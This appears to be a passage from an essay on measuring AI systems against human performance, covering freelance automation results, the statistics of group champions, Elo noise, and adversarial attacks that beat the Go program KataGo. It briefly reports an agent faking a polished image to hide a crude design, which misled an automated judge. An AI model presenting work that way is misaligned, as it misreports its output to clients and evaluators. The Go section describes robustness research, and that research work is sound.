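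### Does contest skill carry over?

The same models do far better on tests with automatic marking than on freelance projects:

| Model | Result with automatic marking | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 75% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks | About 21% |

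The three models with FrontierMath scores rank in the same order on both tests. This suggests that whatever makes a model better at hard mathematics also helps with freelance work, or at least that developers are improving both at once. But the mathematics scores would not have helped anyone predict the automation rates. An OpenAI system using a model comparable to GPT-5.6 had already beaten every finalist at AtCoder, yet GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation, still failed to match ordinary freelancers on nearly four fifths of their projects.

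This is partly because most of the projects need skills that programming contests don't test. An agent may have to operate design software and notice that an animation looks clumsy. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different stone. Claude Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone looked crude up close.

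A client also needs every part of the work. Mazeika and colleagues found incomplete work in 36% of the 2025 agents' failures and damaged or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In a programming contest, by contrast, the entrant submits a single file and immediately learns whether it works.

The lack of a reliable judge may matter even more. Systems such as Nvidia's at the informatics olympiad wrote many programs and tested them before choosing which to submit. An agent can do this with freelance work only if it can tell good work from bad. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, calibrated it on older models and tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For a floor plan project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture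 of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file would see that the design in it was crude.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents did not fail more often on projects that take people longer, although RE-Bench might lead us to expect that they would. Agents failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

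The choice of projects affects the result too. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end software development, which AI agents are probably good at, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. They also left out jobs that require talking to a client or working in a team, which may be harder for agents.

Finally, the human standard is higher than it looks, because a specialist in that kind of work produced each project's reference, and hundreds of freelancers contributed to the collection. An AtCoder champion would presumably fail most of the architecture, animation and jewellery projects. Nobody has asked one person to attempt all 240 projects, but quite possibly no living person would reach 41.3%.

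## The limits of using one top performer as the standard

Chess, Go and programming contests have champions, unlike the Remote Labor Index, and people tend to treat an AI system's win over the best human as decisive.

### The case for the champion

A win over the champion shows whether anyone can still do better, which averages and percentiles do not. About 890 people would still be ahead of a system at the 99th percentile of Codeforces, based on the 89,352 active members counted in a user's analysis, *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles* (2024). Beating the top performer also normally makes it unnecessary to test the system against everyone else, since a system that beats the best member should also beat the people whom that member beats.

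The result is also easy to understand. People could see what Kasparov's defeat meant, while the Metaculus match between professional forecasters and AI systems takes some explaining.

Using a field's top performer as the standard also gives developers less room to choose weak opponents, because the field's ranking exists before the AI system is tested. Researchers who recruit their own human baseline decide who takes the test. But the top performer has to take part, and two of GrandCode's three wins came in rounds that the strongest programmers could not officially enter.

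### The best of a group depends on its size

It is easier to be the best of ten people than the best of 10,000. If ability follows a normal distribution, the chance that all n members of a group fall below a level x is Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the share of the population below x. The expected level of the best member follows from this:

E(best of n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. The integral has no simple solution, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives numerical values for small groups. For large groups, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) give values in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, along with a close approximation, which is the level exceeded by a share of 0.56/n of the population. They want people to stop using the popular shortcut √(2 ln n), which gives 2.80 for a group of 50 when the true value is 2.25.

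The last column below imagines an AI system that performs 2.5 standard deviations above the human average:

| Group size | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Chance that the AI system beats everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 94% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 73% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 54% |
| 500 | 3.04 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | Practically none |

Suppose one mathematical specialism has 50 active researchers and another has 500. The same AI system would probably beat the best researcher in the first and almost certainly lose to the best in the second, even if it is equally far above the typical researcher in both.

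There is some evidence from chess that group size matters this much in practice. *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance* estimates that the best performance rises by about 0.7 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in participants, and finds that this closely matches the observed differences between countries and between men and women. *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009) reports that group size alone would produce 96% of the gap between Germany's 100 best male and 100 best female players, though a later analysis put the share closer to two thirds.

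On a mass contest site, the best members stand out even more than the normal distribution predicts. The Codeforces analysis gives a mean rating of 1205 and a standard deviation of 378. A normal curve with those values would fit the site like this:

| Position among active members | Rating on the normal curve | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| 94th percentile | 1793 | 1900 |
| 99.2nd percentile | 2116 | 2400 |
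| 99.93rd percentile | 2413 | 3000 |
| Best of 89,352 | About 2860 | 3792 (Benq, spring 2026) |

If ratings followed the normal curve, it would be unlikely that any member had reached 3000, but about 60 had. Some members have presumably trained for a decade while most have not, which would make very high ratings more common than the curve predicts.

Top chess ratings are less extreme but also depart from the normal curve. In *Anyone for chess?*, Hjort (2026) fitted a model to the ratings of the 15,424 active players rated at least 2100 internationally, up to Magnus Carlsen at 2840. The ratings thin out more slowly than they would in a normal distribution, so adding players raises the expected best rating by more than it would in one.

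Hjort also points out that a group's spread can matter more than its size. Take two groups that both average 100 on some test, with standard deviations of 15 and 16. If the more varied group has 1,000 members, its expected best score is about 152. The other group would need about 2,200 members to match it. (Hjort puts the necessary increase at 15%, which is roughly right for the logarithm of the group's size but not for the size itself.)

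If only 50 people understand a subject, a system that outperforms the best of them outperforms everyone available, which is good enough for someone who needs the work done. But it does not show that the system has passed the limit of human ability, because a field of 50 has barely tested that limit. That claim is much safer on Codeforces, where adding even more competitors would probably change the top rating only slowly.

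### How often a champion loses

Even the right champion can have a bad day. The Elo formula gives the chance that a slightly weaker rival wins a single game, and from that we can work out the chance that the rival wins most games in a match. The figures below assume that there are no draws and that one game does not affect the next:

| Champion's lead in rating points | Rival wins one game | Rival wins a five-game match | Rival wins a 25-game match |
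|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43% | 37% | 23% |
| 100 | 36% | 25% | 7% |
| 200 | 24% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 400 | 9% | 0.7% | Almost never |

An AI system 100 rating points weaker than the champion would win a five-game match a quarter of the time. Showing that one side is better takes far more games than an exhibition match has. If the real lead is 50 points, the stronger side scores about 57%, and it takes roughly 200 games for that score to be two standard errors above an even result. For a lead of 100 points, about 50 games are enough.

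Elo knew that ratings were noisy. The University at Buffalo material quotes him comparing the rating of players to measuring a cork bobbing on rough water with a yardstick tied to a rope swaying in the wind. His formula treats 200 points as the standard deviation of one player's performance from game to game, so a champion rated 100 points above a rival will often play worse than that rival.

In a larger contest, more rivals could beat the champion. In the Codeforces round that MikeMirzayanov uses as his example, the expected number of rivals finishing ahead of tourist was 0.7. If the rivals' results were independent, tourist would have had a slightly less than 50% chance of winning. The real chance was probably higher, because rivals who beat tourist would tend to do so together, on tourist's bad days.

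A champion's rating also changes. In early spring 2026, Codeforces listed turmax at 3559, 88 points above the 3471 that DeepSeek reported for V4.1 Flash. On a later Codeforces list, turmax was at 3378, 93 points below the model's rating. Benq had 3792 on both lists, most likely because Benq had not competed in between. A rating that stays the same because the person hasn't competed is weak evidence of how they would do today.

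Luck can also make the standard too high. If 12 equally good finalists compete and their scores vary by chance, the winner's score will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above what any of them usually gets. Researchers who compare a single run of an AI system with the winning score are comparing one attempt with the luckiest of 12.

The obvious remedy is to play more games, or to use several leading players and average over many contests, as a rating does. This works well in chess but is harder with a yearly final, where anyone defending the comparison has to rely on the margin of victory instead. At the AtCoder algorithmic final, OpenAI's 8,300 points against the runner-up's 4,300 are much more convincing than its first place alone.

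### Different people are best at different problems

Most fields consist of many kinds of problem, and the person with the best total is seldom the best at all of them. People specialise, and on any one problem somebody may happen to know the right trick. Here is an invented contest with three specialists and an AI system:

| Contestant | Geometry | Algebra | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
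| Ana | 10 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| Ben | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| Chen | 5 | 4 | 10 | 19 |
| AI system | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The AI system's total score is at least five points higher than any person's, but on each problem at least one person did better. Ana did better on geometry, so she is still the better one to ask about a geometry problem.

How large this difference gets depends on how general the skill is. Suppose 100 people attempt ten problems, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's scores on any two of them. A person's average over k problems then has a standard deviation of √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), measured in standard deviations of a single problem. Multiplying this by 2.51, the expected best of 100, gives the average score of the overall winner:

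| Correlation between problems | Overall winner's average | Average of the best human score on each problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
| 0.9 | 2.39 | 2.51 |

If the correlation is 0.5, an AI system that scores exactly 2 on every problem has about a 70% chance of finishing ahead of all 100 people, which would make it "better than every human" overall. But on nine of the ten problems, on average, at least one person will score higher than the system.

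AI systems can also be uneven, as o3 was on Codeforces, and a total score then hides the weak areas of both the AI and the human. At the 2025 ICPC finals, Google's system solved a problem that defeated every human team but missed two that human teams solved. At the 2026 AtCoder algorithmic final, OpenAI's system passed the stricter test of missing no problem that a human solved, because it solved all five.

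A fair objection to the problem-by-problem standard is that no human meets it either. It also picks the best person after seeing the results, so it partly rewards luck. In real life, someone with a problem has to choose whom to ask before knowing who will solve it. In a fair version, the organisers would name a specialist for each problem in advance and compare the AI system with that person. This standard would be harder to meet than beating one champion but easier than beating the best of 100 with hindsight, and it is probably the most useful comparison for many research fields.

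### Go programs that lost to weaker players

Everything so far concerns how well an AI system does on average. A system with an excellent average can still fail badly in particular situations, and the best-documented case is in Go.

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its neural network, but in the games it only made legal moves. It learned to steer KataGo into a type of position that KataGo misjudged. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

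The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a lost game, and the estimate often didn't fall until one move before the decisive capture.

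The attacker beat a program that beats professionals, but it lost to amateurs. Using a champion as the standard assumes that whoever beats the best player will also beat the others, and these results break that assumption. By the Elo formula, the attacker's score of 97.3% means a lead of about 620 points, which would rank it far above the program. Its losses to amateurs would put it far below professionals, so no single rating can fit all three results.

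One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Others later used the same weakness to beat several more leading programs.

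KataGo's developers began training it on examples of such positions in December 2022. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against it, but after further training the attacker was winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Besides the developers' own, they tried nine rounds of alternately improving the attacker and the defender, and a new program built on a different kind of neural network. The table gives the results of attackers trained or retrained against each version:

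| Program under attack | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

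The defences made attacks harder without preventing them. For example, another new attacker beat the version from the nine rounds in 81% of games when that version examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one known attack took few resources, but slight variations, which a human would handle just as easily, defeated the program again. A human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks.

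KataGo was still superhuman by the standard of beating the champion. That standard only ever meant winning a normal match, and a champion who didn't know about the weakness would have lost one. The attackers could also play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, an advantage no human champion gives an opponent. A person who lost this way would probably become suspicious after a game or two.

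Still, anyone who wants to rely on an AI system needs to know how it performs against people who have studied it. One way to keep a champion as the standard would be to let challengers practise against the system for months before the match. The contests that OpenAI and Nvidia entered offered no such practice. AtCoder's organisers chose a heuristic problem that they expected to favour humans, but they had no copy of OpenAI's system to try it on. The contest results are therefore good evidence of how strong these systems are on new problems from skilled setters, but only weak evidence about their worst failures.

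### After the champion has lost

Once an AI system reliably beats the best human, further matches between them add almost no information about the size of its lead. The best chess programs are rated about 760 points above Carlsen. With that rating gap, the Elo formula predicts that he would score about five points in 400 games. If the gap were 1,000 rating points, he would score about one. Telling these gaps apart would take hundreds of games, which nobody wants to play, so the programs play each other instead.

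Games between programs are close enough to show which program is stronger and whether a new version has improved. They cannot measure the gap between programs and human players, because the programs form a separate rating pool. A program that sometimes loses to others has a finite rating within that pool, unlike a system that wins every replayed contest.

In chess, programs are now also used as the standard for judging humans. The University at Buffalo course measures human players by how often they choose the program's preferred move, and by how much their other moves worsen their position according to the program. In games from 2010 to 2019, the average loss in position by this measure fell almost linearly as players' ratings rose.

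The champion can remain useful as a standard for longer if we limit the system's resources. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo becomes superhuman when it examines about 64 positions per move, whereas their program with the different network needed 32,768 to reach the level of top humans. Both can match a champion, but the second needs roughly 500 times as many positions. A test that measured only whether each program could beat the best human would miss this difference.

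Cost can separate systems that solve the same research problems, as it did for the two systems that solved the same five problems in First Proof's second batch. Clients also care about cost directly, but it changes whenever a company changes its prices. Time is more stable and can separate systems that all get full marks, though a company can often shorten it by using more processors.

A raw margin in points is harder to interpret. In Go, the number of handicap stones a program can give a professional measures its lead in terms players understand. In other contests, people can estimate how much longer humans would need to reach the same result, as Psyho did after the 2026 AtCoder heuristic final. Organisers could measure this directly by letting the finalists continue.

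All of these measures use problems that people have already solved. Open problems go further, but they make an irregular scale because nobody knows how hard one is until someone solves it, a failed attempt may not show how close the system came, and each problem works only once. The number of people who have tried also matters. A conjecture that ten mathematicians considered for an afternoon is a much lower standard than one that thousands have worked on for a century, so a list of solved problems should record how much effort people had already put into each one.

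Beating the champion was arguably always meant to be a milestone rather than a measure of ability. This seems right for chess, where people only needed to find out once whether any human could still beat the best program in a normal game. In younger fields the answer may not be final, since people can learn from the systems that beat them. The people who beat KataGo learned their winning strategy from another program.
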